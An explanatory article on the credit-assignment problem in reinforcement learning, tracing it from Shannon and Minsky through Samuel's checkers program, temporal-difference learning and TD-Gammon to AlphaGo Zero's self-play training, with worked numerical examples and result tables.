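# Learning from game rules through self-play, and the credit-assignment problem

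## What is the credit-assignment problem?

The credit-assignment problem is how to work out how much each of many actions contributed to a later result. It arises when a person, an animal or a program learns by trial and error but finds out how well it did only after a long series of choices. Programs that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi from the rules alone had to deal with this problem, and so does a language model trained on problems where an automatic check marks only the final answer.

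When a chess player resigns after forty moves, the result alone doesn't show which move lost the game. It may have been the last move, a blunder that gave away a rook, or a quiet pawn move on turn twelve that exposed the king, after which the player chose the best available move every time and still lost.

In principle, the moves that lost a chess game can be identified exactly. Claude Shannon pointed out in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) that, because chess has no dice or hidden cards, every position is a forced win, a forced loss or a draw. These can be scored as +1, −1 and 0 from one player's side. That player's moves can only maintain or lower this value, and the moves that lost the game are those that lowered it. But Shannon estimated that a typical position has about thirty legal moves and a typical game lasts about forty moves, which gives about 10^120 possible continuations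 from the start. A machine that examined one continuation every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A learner therefore has to estimate the values from games it has played.

### The basic terms

The vocabulary for such estimates comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from a numerical signal of success. The program that makes the choices is the *agent*. The situation it faces is the *state* (here, the position on the board), and each move is an *action*. The agent's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, it uses to choose actions. After each action the agent may receive a number, the *reward*. In chess the natural choice is 0 after every move until the game ends, then +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. One complete game is an *episode*.

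The *return* is the total reward from a given moment to the end of the episode. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they lie:

return from step *t* = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

Without discounting (γ = 1), all forty moves of the lost game have a return of −1, including the blunder and the best defence. With γ = 0.99, the last move still has a return of −1, but the first has about −0.68. Discounting therefore puts more blame on later moves regardless of their quality, which doesn't help if the pawn move on turn twelve lost the game.

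Two other quantities assign credit better. The *value function* gives the expected return from a state if the agent keeps following its current policy. The *advantage* of an action is the expected return after taking it minus the value of the state, so it measures how much better the action is than the policy's average action there. Suppose that in some position the policy castles 50% of the time, retreats a knight 30% of the time and pushes a pawn 20% of the time, and that these moves lead to average returns of +0.2, 0 and −0.5. The value of the position is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0. The pawn push therefore has an advantage of −0.5, which is a reasonable estimate of its share of the blame.

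A player who knew all these values could divide up the loss without remainder. If the game started at a value of 0 and ended at −1, there is a drop of 1 to account for. Each of the player's own moves accounts for its advantage, and each reply by the opponent accounts for however much it moved the value away from what the player should have expected. The contributions add up to −1. (This holds for γ = 1.)

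The difficulty is that no agent starts out knowing these values. Pignatelli and colleagues define credit assignment as learning an action's influence on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. They find that researchers agree on the intuition but disagree about how to measure that influence, and the advantage is one of several candidate measures. Researchers disagree partly because an action's influence depends on what the agent does next. Picking up a key, for example, is worth nothing to an agent that will never open the door. Assigning credit correctly also takes more than knowing how to play well. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a small maze in which only the first turn determines whether the agent gets the reward. An agent that always takes the correct first turn plays perfectly, but it may still give later turns credit they don't deserve.

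### What the rules supply

The rules of a board game give a learner the legal moves in any position, the position that follows each move, and the result at the end. Shannon thought chess was a good subject for a machine partly because its rules clearly define both the permitted moves and the goal. But the rules leave out nearly everything a strong player knows. For example, they don't include the familiar scale on which a queen is worth nine pawns and a rook five. Shannon classed this scale among the generalisations that players have drawn from many games, each open to counterexamples.

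The rules are enough to generate complete games without a human opponent. In *self-play*, a system trains against current or past copies of itself, and the rules define the board, the legal moves and the result. Chess and Go have two properties that make self-play simpler. Both are *zero-sum* games, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss, so a single result scores both players. Both also have *perfect information*, which means that every player sees the whole position. Shannon contrasted this with Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which the players do not see each other's moves.

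The result of a game still gives a program little information about how to play better. In supervised learning, a program trains on examples with the correct answers attached, so every error shows what the output should have been. A reward only grades what the program did, so a program that loses a game isn't told which moves would have avoided the loss. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compares the source of the reward to a film critic who can dislike a film without having any idea of how to make a better one.

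### Minsky's million decisions

Marvin Minsky named the credit-assignment problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). He observed that a game of chess or checkers has a definite criterion of success, but that a vast number of internal decisions lead to each win or loss. The problem is how to divide credit for the result among those decisions. If a million decisions went into a win, for example, could the machine give each of them a millionth of the credit?

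Minsky granted that dividing credit equally works in certain machines whose connections contribute more or less independently, but he added that such machines are correspondingly weak at solving problems. In chess, decisions depend on each other, so a rook sacrifice can be good or bad depending on the follow-up. Dividing credit equally also rewards the bad moves in every won game and punishes the good moves in every lost one. Averaging over enough games can cancel some of those mistakes, provided that the machine changes its habits only slightly after each game. Minsky objected to the time this takes. He expected running times to become "fantastic" once decisions form hierarchies and the adjustments are small enough to settle down.

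Minsky's remedies all shorten the gap between a decision and the judgment of whether it succeeded. The designer should define success locally, so that a part of the machine can succeed or fail at its own job before the whole task ends. Subgoals provide this local measure of success, and when the machine reaches a goal, it strengthens whatever produced the subgoals along the way. The machine should also meet problems in a graded sequence, starting with one it can solve with its initial resources and moving to ones that need only simple combinations of methods it has already learned. The only alternatives Minsky saw to such a sequence were to build in advanced abilities at the start or to explore on the scale of organic evolution.

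He also sketched a device that learns which signals tend to come before reward and gives its own partial rewards when those signals appear. Arthur Samuel's checkers program already did something similar by correcting its evaluation of a position after every move, using a deeper look-ahead.

Allen Newell, another pioneer of the field, shared Minsky's view that final results gave too little information. In a passage Minsky quoted, Newell found it "extremely doubtful" that "win, lose or draw" held enough information for any learning "over available time scales". As a rough comparison, a result with three possible values carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, while recording one player's forty choices, each among thirty legal moves, takes about 196 bits. Newell wanted each game to yield far more information, so he proposed breaking the program into many mechanisms, each with its own test.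 Every tactic would be evidence about the rules that found it, and every move by the opponent would be evidence about the program's predictions.

He doubted that there was enough time as much as he doubted that there was enough information, and the computers of the 1950s could play few games. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, is the best-known later answer to this doubt, because its only outside feedback in training was the result of each game it played against itself.

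### Friedberg's program-writing program

Minsky also cited a failed system, built by R. M. Friedberg, that tried to write programs for a very simple simulated computer. A typical task was to take two stored bits, compute their logical AND (1 if both bits are 1, otherwise 0) and put the answer in a given place. The system generated a random program of 64 instructions, ran it, and recorded whether it succeeded. After a success, it raised the chance that the same instructions would appear again in the same locations. In effect, it searched for a good instruction for each of the 64 locations more or less separately.

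According to Minsky, the system learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Friedberg and his colleagues then changed the generator and the reinforcement rule, and gave the machine a few useful instructions to start with. After these changes, it performed only a little worse than chance. The researchers took some comfort in finding that versions with the reinforcement mechanism generally did better than versions without it.

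Minsky disagreed, arguing that each improvement might simply have made the search more random, which would bring its results closer to those of a random search. He wanted to see the machine beat chance before anyone claimed that the learning mechanism worked. He thought the fault was that the system credited single instructions, when credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions, such as subroutines. An instruction that fetches a bit, for example, is useful only if another instruction then uses that bit.

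Minsky reported, and partly shared, a competing explanation. Changing one instruction in a program usually changes its behavior either not at all or completely, so a search that moves in small steps gets little indication of which changes bring it closer to a solution. Both problems probably contributed, and the published results do not cleanly separate their effects. Friedberg's group had its clearest success when it split a problem into parts and solved them in order, without using reinforcement.

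### Over time, among parts and among agents

The chess player's question is about credit *over time*, meaning which of a sequence of actions led to the result. Richard Sutton made this the subject of his doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), and it is what most reinforcement learning researchers mean when they say just "credit assignment".

Credit can also go to the *parts of one system*. After a learner with a neural network decides that a move was bad, it must still choose which of the network's many numerical weights to change. Backpropagation, the standard method for training such networks, does this by computing how much a slight change in each weight would change the error. Friedberg faced a version of the same problem with his 64 locations, but had no comparable method to solve it.

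Finally, credit may have to be divided among *several agents* who share one result. Agogino and Tumer, in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, give the example of robot soccer, where a learning algorithm must judge how much one player contributed to the team's win. They also show how the chess player's problem can be recast as this one. If every state has its own small learner, which chooses only where to go next, the agent's path is the joint product of those choices, and dividing credit among moments becomes dividing it among learners.

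Researchers use "structural" for both of these last forms. Agogino and Tumer apply it to the players in a team, and Pignatelli and colleagues apply it to the weights of a network.

### Exploration and the choice of reward

Credit assignment is easy to confuse with *exploration*, the search for experiences worth learning from. Tavakoli, in *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, treats them as separate but interdependent problems, with credit assignment making use of the experiences that exploration finds. A chess program that never sacrifices a piece will collect no evidence about sacrifices, however well it assigns credit for the moves it plays. If a program happens to find a winning sacrifice but credits the wrong move, it has explored successfully but learned the wrong lesson. Minsky's complaint about Friedberg's later versions rests on this distinction,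 since he thought wider exploration was being mistaken for better credit assignment.

Deciding what to reward is a separate problem from credit assignment, which takes the reward as given and traces it back to actions. Credit assignment can work perfectly even when the reward measures the wrong thing. According to Barto, Samuel's checkers program measured the quality of play by piece advantage, which is closely related to winning but not the same thing. In chess, a learner with perfect credit assignment and a reward for captured pieces would identify exactly which moves won material, but it could still be checkmated with all its own pieces on the board.

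Minsky's own remedies blur this distinction. Someone has to decide which subgoals to reward, and a poor choice will teach the machine to pursue a subgoal at the expense of the game. Letting the machine choose does not remove this risk. Minsky's device learned to issue its own rewards, and he warned that the system's values might drift until they no longer served its task.

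## How can a program learn from final results alone?

A program that sees only the final result of each game can still learn to judge the positions along the way. In *Monte Carlo* learning, it waits for the game to end and then moves its estimate of every position towards the result. In *temporal-difference* learning, it moves each estimate towards the one it makes a turn later. Either correction can also serve as credit or blame for the move the program made in that position.

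A short example shows how the two differ. A program makes four moves and loses. A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, with no draws or discounting, so the value of a position is the chance of winning from it. The program's estimates of that chance before each move are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2.

### Crediting every move with the result

The Monte Carlo error is the return minus the estimate. In the lost game the return is 0 from every position, so the errors are −0.5, −0.6, −0.7 and −0.2. After the game, the program shifts each estimate by a small fraction of its error. With a fraction of 0.1, the third estimate falls from 0.7 to 0.63. If the program keeps playing the same way, its estimate for a position it visits often will settle near the average result from there.

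The same errors can train a policy directly. REINFORCE, the basic *policy gradient* method, changes the weights θ of the policy network after each game:

change in θ = α · Σ [G(t) − b(s(t))] · ∇ log π(a(t) | s(t))

The sum Σ runs over the program's moves. π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action *a* in state *s*, and ∇ log π is the direction of weight change that makes the chosen move more likely. G(t) is the return from move *t*, α is a small step size, and b is a *baseline*, a number to compare the return with. The update makes a move more likely if its return is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

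Without a baseline (b = 0), the lost game would change nothing, because its return is 0. Every won game would credit all of its moves equally, which Minsky had already criticised as too slow. Scoring a win as 101 and a loss as 100 would be worse. The game would be the same, but every result would strongly reinforce every move, and the small difference between winning and losing would be hard to detect.

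Using the value estimate as the baseline avoids this, because each move is then credited with the difference between the game's result and the estimate. The baseline doesn't change the average update as long as it depends only on the position, not on the move. The probabilities of the possible moves always add up to 1, so the baseline's effects on them cancel out over many games. A poor baseline therefore makes learning noisier but doesn't push it in the wrong direction.

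Even with a good baseline, a single game is weak evidence. In the example, all four moves get negative errors, even though the program's prospects seemed to improve after the first two. A result also reflects every later choice by both players, so the noise grows with the number of decisions. Suppose one move wins 55% of the time and another wins 45%. Each result is either 0 or 1, so it differs from the move's true chance of winning by about 0.5, which is five times the gap between the moves. The program would need about 200 games with each move for the gap to be twice its standard error. For a gap of one percentage point, it would need about 20,000 games with each move.

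### Correcting each prediction by the next

Temporal-difference learning doesn't wait for the result. Its error compares two successive estimates:

δ(t) = r(t) + γ·V(s(t+1)) − V(s(t))

V is the estimated value and r(t) is the reward after move *t*. In the example there is no reward until the end, so each error is just the next estimate minus the current one. After the last move, the result takes the place of the next estimate. The errors are +0.1, +0.1, −0.5 and −0.2, and the large drop points to the third move. (Each error also covers the opponent's reply, so the drop could mean that the opponent found an unusually strong answer to a reasonable move.)

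The four errors add up to −0.5, which is the Monte Carlo error of the first move. In general, without discounting, a move's Monte Carlo error is the sum of the temporal-difference errors from that move to the end of the game. Monte Carlo learning therefore adjusts the first move's value for the collapse two moves later, while temporal-difference learning adjusts it only for what happened by the next turn. This is why temporal-difference errors are usually less noisy.

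The drawback is bias, because the method judges a move by an estimate that may be wrong. Suppose the second move was the blunder, and the true chance of winning before the third move was 0.2, not the estimated 0.7. With correct estimates, the errors would be +0.1, −0.4, 0 and −0.2. The program instead gives the blunder +0.1 and the harmless third move −0.5. Playing more games won't average this mistake away as long as the estimate stays at 0.7. The Monte Carlo error of the second move is −0.6, which at least has the right sign.

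The bias can shrink as the program learns. The −0.5 error lowers the false estimate of 0.7, and once it is low enough, the second move starts to get the blame in later games. But this takes time, especially at the start of training. If every estimate is 0.5, the errors in the lost game are 0, 0, 0 and −0.5, so the program changes only its estimate for the last position, which falls to 0.45 with a step size of 0.1. If the program plays the same game again, the position before that gets an error of −0.05, and each further repeat extends the effect of the loss back by one more position.

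### Combining the two with λ

A parameter λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets how much later errors count towards an earlier move:

credit(t) = δ(t) + γλ·δ(t+1) + (γλ)²·δ(t+2) + …

With λ = 0, a move gets only its own temporal-difference error, and with λ = 1 it gets the Monte Carlo error. For values in between, the credits are easiest to calculate backwards from the end, adding λ times the next move's credit to each move's own error. With λ = 0.5, the fourth move gets −0.2. The third gets −0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.6, the second gets 0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.2, and the first gets 0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.

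| Move | Estimate before it | Monte Carlo error | Temporal-difference error | Credit with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.6 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

*Generalized advantage estimation* puts these credits into the policy gradient in place of the return minus the baseline. *TD(λ)* uses the same kind of mixture to correct the value estimates. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gives the rule he used to train a backgammon program:

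change in w = α · [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] · Σ λ^(t−k) · ∇Y(k)

Y(t) is the network's prediction at step *t*, w stands for its weights, and the sum runs over the positions *k* from the start of the game up to *t*. This sum is the *eligibility trace*, a fading record of the positions that led to the current one. At each step the program multiplies the trace by λ and adds the current position, so it can learn during the game without storing the whole game. When the estimate drops by 0.5 after the third move, the third position gets −0.5, the second −0.25 and the first −0.125. If each position has its own separate estimate, and the program waits until the game is over to apply the changes, these shares add up to the credits in the table.

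The best λ depends on how accurate the program's estimates are. In the case where the second move was the real blunder, λ = 0.5 gives that move −0.2, so a moderate λ is enough to correct the sign. Estimates tend to be worst at the start of training, and Tesauro suggested starting with a large λ and lowering it as learning progresses.

A program can also learn a policy and a value function at the same time. Barto describes such an *actor-critic* system, which he built with Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson in 1983 to balance a pole. The only outside signal was a penalty when the pole fell. The critic learned to predict that penalty by temporal differences, and the actor used changes in those predictions as immediate feedback on whether its latest action had helped.

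### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel used later predictions to correct earlier ones about 25 years before Sutton's thesis on temporal credit assignment. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes his program, which scored positions with a weighted sum of features, such as how freely each side could move. To choose a move, the program looked at least three moves ahead, scored the positions it reached, and worked back to the current position, assuming each side would pick its best option.

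At each turn, the program compared the score it had saved for its previous position with the look-ahead score of the current one. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, so the features that had counted in the position's favour should have had more weight. If the new score was lower, they should have had less. Samuel called this difference *delta*, and it closely resembles a temporal-difference error.

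A program's scores can agree with its later scores and still be wrong. Samuel pointed out in a footnote that a program could achieve perfect agreement by counting the squares on the board, since their number never changes. He prevented this by including a term for piece advantage that the program couldn't alter. In temporal-difference learning, the final result serves the same purpose. A program that rates every position 0.5 has no error until the end of the game, when its rating differs from the result.

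Samuel also had to decide how far back to assign credit. His program at first ignored any delta below a minimum size, so quiet preparatory moves got no credit, and later positions that allowed spectacular moves got it instead. He changed the program to keep comparing new positions with the same earlier one until delta was large enough, and then to correct the earlier position's score. He admitted that this could assign credit to positions that came too early.

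For self-play, Samuel split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after each of its moves, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. After about three losses, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to push it out of a dead end.

In the first 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. Its play improved until it struck people as "a better-than-average player", but its weights were unstable, and at least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point. After several changes to the method, Alpha won 18 of another 28 games, lost 4 and drew 6. Samuel warned that the two series weren't strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from copying Alpha during part of the second.

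In 8 to 10 hours of machine time, Samuel's checkers program could learn to play better than he could. Besides the rules, he gave it the list of features and the piece-advantage term. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported great improvements from new techniques, but the program still couldn't outplay checkers masters.

### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro of IBM came much closer to the best human players with TD-Gammon. In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers around a track in opposite directions. A player can hit a lone opposing checker and send it back to the start, and a sufficiently one-sided win, or *gammon*, counts double. TD-Gammon used a neural network to estimate each side's chances of a normal win and a gammon. It scored the position after every legal move and chose the move that was best for the player whose turn it was.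 It learned by TD(λ) from games in which it played both sides.

Working out the exact value of every backgammon position was not feasible. There are about 10^20 positions, and Barto and his colleagues calculated that the fastest computers of the day would have needed over 1,000 years to go through them once. TD-Gammon trained only on positions that came up in its own games.

TD-Gammon started with random weights, so it played terribly at first, and its games could last thousands of turns, compared with 50 to 60 between people. In the first experiments, the network's only input was the number of checkers at each location. Tesauro found that it learned to hit the opponent and protect its own checkers within a few thousand games. The best of these networks trained on 200,000 games and reached a strong intermediate level, matching Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from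 recorded expert games using hand-made features.

Tesauro then gave the new network Neurogammon's features too, which encoded expert concepts such as the strength of a blockade. All the versions that played against leading experts had this help:

| Version | Training games | Human opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 300,000 | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis | lost 13 points over 51 games |
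| 2.0 (1992) | 800,000 | several top players at a World Cup event | lost 7 points over 38 games |
| 2.1 (1993) | 1.5 million | Bill Robertie | lost 1 point over 40 games |

For comparison, most commercial programs of the time lost well over one point per game to world-class players. The improvement from version 1.0 to 2.0 came from deeper look-ahead as well as more training. Forty games of backgammon involve a lot of luck, so the last result can't show whether TD-Gammon was slightly better or worse than Robertie, a former world champion. He estimated the difference between the program and the world's best players at a few hundredths of a point per game.

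TD-Gammon also changed how experts played. For 30 years, nearly all of them had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by *slotting*, which means moving a checker to a valuable point where the opponent had a good chance of hitting it. TD-Gammon rated separating the two checkers furthest from home more highly. To compare the two moves, it made Monte Carlo estimates by playing out each resulting position thousands of times with different dice. These estimates depended on its own style of play and could have reflected the same weaknesses, but players who tried the new move did well in tournaments. By 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play, although it later made a partial return for the 2-1.

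The program did all this with fairly inaccurate values. Tesauro found that they were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, while choosing between good moves often requires much finer distinctions. But the positions after two candidate moves look alike, so the network tends to misjudge both by about the same amount, and the better move still gets the higher value. Similarly, if all the estimates in the four-move game are 0.1 too high, the first three temporal-difference errors stay the same and only the last one changes, from −0.2 to −0.3.

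### Why backgammon suited the method

Tesauro thought the dice helped in several ways. They forced the program into a wide variety of positions, even though it always chose the move it rated highest. Without dice, a program that plays itself can keep repeating a narrow set of games and settle on a terrible strategy that works only against itself. Researchers had already seen such problems in checkers and Go.

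Backgammon games also end even when both sides play at random, because checkers go backwards only after a hit. In a game without dice, two untrained networks might repeat the same moves forever and never receive a result to learn from. The dice also mean that a small change in a backgammon position usually makes only a small change in the chance of winning. In chess, moving one pawn can turn a forced win into a forced loss, and such abrupt changes are harder for a network to learn.

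Tesauro also noticed that the network first learned simple rules, for example that exposed checkers are bad. These rules ignored the rest of the board but were already enough to beat a typical human beginner. The network could then learn the exceptions.

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, argued that the learning succeeded mostly because of the game itself. They trained a similar network without temporal differences or any other way to credit individual moves. They started with all weights at zero, made a slightly altered copy, and had the two play a few games. If the copy won enough of them, they moved the original's weights 5% of the way towards the copy's. After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences.

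They concluded that temporal-difference learning had helped TD-Gammon but was "not essential for its success". When their network played itself, each side's chance of winning typically stayed between about 15% and 85% while the two sides could still hit each other. An early mistake rarely decided the game, so later moves still affected the result and the program could learn from them.

The experiment shows that a program can learn decent backgammon from results without crediting individual moves. It is weaker evidence about expert play, because Pollack and Blair compared their network with Tesauro's early ones from 1992, not with the later versions that played the experts. Tesauro partly disagreed even with that comparison.

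Other researchers soon tried temporal-difference learning on games without dice. Tesauro reported encouraging early results in chess and Go, and an Othello network that convincingly beat a fairly strong conventional program. But in 1998 Pollack and Blair still thought that TD-Gammon was the only program to have started with so little and become so good.

Tesauro had expected chess and Go to be harder than backgammon. A piece's value in these games depends more on the pieces around it, so the simple rules that gave TD-Gammon a good start might produce play far below a beginner's level. The programs would also need another source of variety, such as random starting positions or partly random move choices. The researchers working on Go and Othello had already found added randomness important.

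Chess also requires more calculation. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's best backgammon players, rated TD-Gammon's general judgment far above his own, but thought people could find better moves in positions where they could calculate the answer. This weakness mattered little in backgammon, where the dice and the legal moves create several hundred possibilities per turn, so nobody can calculate very far. In chess, a program with excellent general judgment can still lose because it misses a forced checkmate a few moves away.

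## How did AlphaGo Zero go from the rules to superhuman play?

AlphaGo Zero learned Go by searching ahead from each position, playing the moves the search selected, and training its neural network to suggest those moves without the search. The improved network then made the next searches stronger. Learning from search in this way was a change from TD-Gammon, which had relied mostly on its network's general evaluation of positions.

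In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid. Players capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. DeepMind's earlier Go programs began by imitating human experts. One, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues then dropped the human games and started from random play, as they report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

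### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network with two outputs. The network's input is the current board position, the seven before it, and the colour to play. It needs the earlier positions because Go forbids certain repetitions. The *move output*, p, is a policy that gives a probability for each of the 361 points on the board and for passing. The *value output*, v, is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates whether the player to move will win.

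The network starts with random weights, and training repeats these steps:

1. In each position, the program runs a tree search, using the network to decide where to look. The search returns a probability π for every move, based on how often it examined that move.
2. The program chooses a move from these search probabilities. It does this for both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
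3. It stores every position together with its search probabilities and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
4. Training changes the network's weights to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.
5. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the job of generating games.

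The training step reduces this loss, which measures the network's error on a position:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value output, so the value output learns by the Monte Carlo method. The second term sums over all moves *a* and is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's. The last term penalises large weights θ, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

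Go has no element of chance, so the designers had to add randomness to vary the training games. For the first 30 moves of each game, the program picks a move with a probability proportional to how often the search examined it. After that, it plays the most examined move. At the start of every search, it also mixes random noise into the network's suggestions, with a weight of 25%, so that the search may try any legal move. The search can still reject moves that turn out to be bad.

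### How the search decides where to look

AlphaGo Zero uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each *simulation* starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the search has not evaluated. The network evaluates this position once, and the search uses the result to update the average value of every move on the path. This evaluation replaces the *rollouts* that older Go programs used to judge such positions, which were fast games played to the end with simple rules for choosing moves.

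For each move *a* in a position *s*, the search keeps the network's original probability P, the number of visits N, and the mean value Q of the positions it reached through that move. It follows the move with the highest score:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(s, a))

ΣN is the total number of visits to all moves in the position, and c is a constant that controls exploration. The second part of the score is a bonus for moves to which the network assigns a high probability but which the search has rarely tried. The bonus shrinks as a move gets more visits, so the choice eventually depends mostly on the mean value.

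Suppose a position has three moves, c is 1, and the search has made 16 visits, so the square root is 4:

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.6 × 4 / 11 ≈ 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 × 4 / 6 = 0.20 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.1 × 4 / 2 = 0.20 | 0.20 |

The search examines B next, although the network gave A twice the probability of being the right move. If the next two visits to B both returned −0.3, its mean would fall to about 0.13 and its score to 0.29. The search would then go back to A, whose score would be 0.33.

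### Why the search can teach the network

If the mean values in the example stayed the same, a search of 1,600 simulations would visit A about 114 times, B about 1,474 times and C about 12 times. The search probabilities would be 0.07, 0.92 and 0.01, compared with the network's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Training on this position would therefore greatly raise the probability the network assigns to B.

The search usually evaluates moves more accurately than the network alone. The network assesses a position in a single pass, while the search compares moves by examining what could follow each one, including the opponent's best replies. The search also averages many evaluations, so some of the network's errors cancel out. When a line of play reaches the end of the game, the search uses the exact result given by the rules instead of the network's estimate.

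This process does not guarantee improvement, because if the value output is badly wrong about a whole type of position, the search can choose the wrong move and the network will learn to copy it. Repeatedly training the value output on actual game results counteracts such errors. Silver and colleagues describe the method as a form of *policy iteration*, a classic procedure that alternates between estimating how good a policy is and using those estimates to improve it.

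The search also changes how the program assigns credit. Unlike REINFORCE, the program never trains its move output on the game's result, so a good move in a lost game can still become more likely if the search favored it. The result affects the move output only indirectly, by correcting the value output that later searches use.

A game of 200 moves therefore produces one result but 200 training examples for choosing moves. Each example also covers moves the program could have played but didn't. This is possible because the program knows the rules, so its search can try a move, see what follows, and return to the same position to try another.

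### The results

The first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games, with 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. Training used 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions. Silver and colleagues saw steady improvement, without the oscillations and forgetting that earlier research on self-play had led them to expect.

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the exact version that had beaten Lee Sedol, after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours, it played AlphaGo Lee with the same two-hour time limits as the Lee Sedol match and won 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48 TPUs spread over many machines.

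A second run used a network with twice as many layers, started again from random weights, and produced 29 million games in about 40 days. Silver and colleagues then ran a tournament with five seconds per move and rated the programs on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games:

| Program | Learned from | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | self-play | 5,185 |
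| AlphaGo Master | human games, then self-play | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | human games, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | self-play | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games. In a separate match with two hours per player, AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11.

The last row shows how much the search still contributed after training. Without search, the network always played the move with the highest probability, and was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten the European champion in 2015. With search, the rating was 2,130 points higher. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win fewer than one game in 200,000 against the version with search. The network had learned enough from the search to play very well without it, but superhuman play still required looking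 ahead.

### Did human games hold the program back?

To compare self-play with imitation, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games from the KGS Go server. On a separate set of professional games, this network predicted 54.3% of the moves, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network after three days of training. But AlphaGo Zero beat the player built on the human-trained network within 24 hours of starting its own training.

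The paper is inconsistent about which network better predicted the winners of those professional games. Its text says the human-trained network did, but its table of final errors lists a lower error for the self-play network (0.177) than for the human-trained one (0.207).

The experiment shows that predicting expert moves well is not the same as playing well. It doesn't isolate the effect of human data, because the two networks also had different kinds of targets. The human-trained network's target in each position was the single move the person played, while the self-play network's target came from a search that had compared the alternatives. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it started from human games and then used the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. It was far stronger than the human-trained network, but it also used hand-made features and rollouts, so its loss to AlphaGo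 Zero doesn't isolate the effect of human data either.

In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) argued that the change of algorithm made the program so much more powerful. The design of the network also mattered a great deal. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same self-play games to measure separately the effects of two changes from AlphaGo Lee. Using a *residual* network, which has shortcuts that carry information past some of its layers, added over 600 Elo points. Merging the separate move and value networks into one added about another 600.

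The merged network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at judging positions. It also needed less computation, so the search could do more in the same time. Because the training games came from a finished AlphaGo Zero, the test measures how well each design learned from good data, not how far the older design would have got by generating its own.

### How accurate is "rules alone"?

AlphaGo Zero started with no human games, opening moves or hand-made measures of a good position. Its designers also left out a rule, standard in earlier programs, that stopped them from filling in their own safe territory. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored some previously unknown variations. But it learned surprisingly late about *ladders*, long chains of forced captures that human beginners learn early.

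Silver and colleagues list the knowledge that the program did have:

- **The rules**, including the legal moves, the position after each move, and the score of a finished game. The search used them as well as the training games. A game also ended after 722 moves if the players had not both passed.
- **A precise scoring system.** Training used Tromp-Taylor scoring, because human scoring rules are not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled who owns each area.
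- **The geometry of the board.** The network received the position as a 19×19 image, and its layers looked for patterns among neighbouring points.
- **The symmetries of Go.** Rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value, so each position gave eight training examples. The program also always saw the board from the side of the player to move.

People made other choices that the list leaves out. They took the network design from image recognition and used networks from earlier runs to tune the search settings automatically. They had also spent years building Go programs and knew which approaches were promising.

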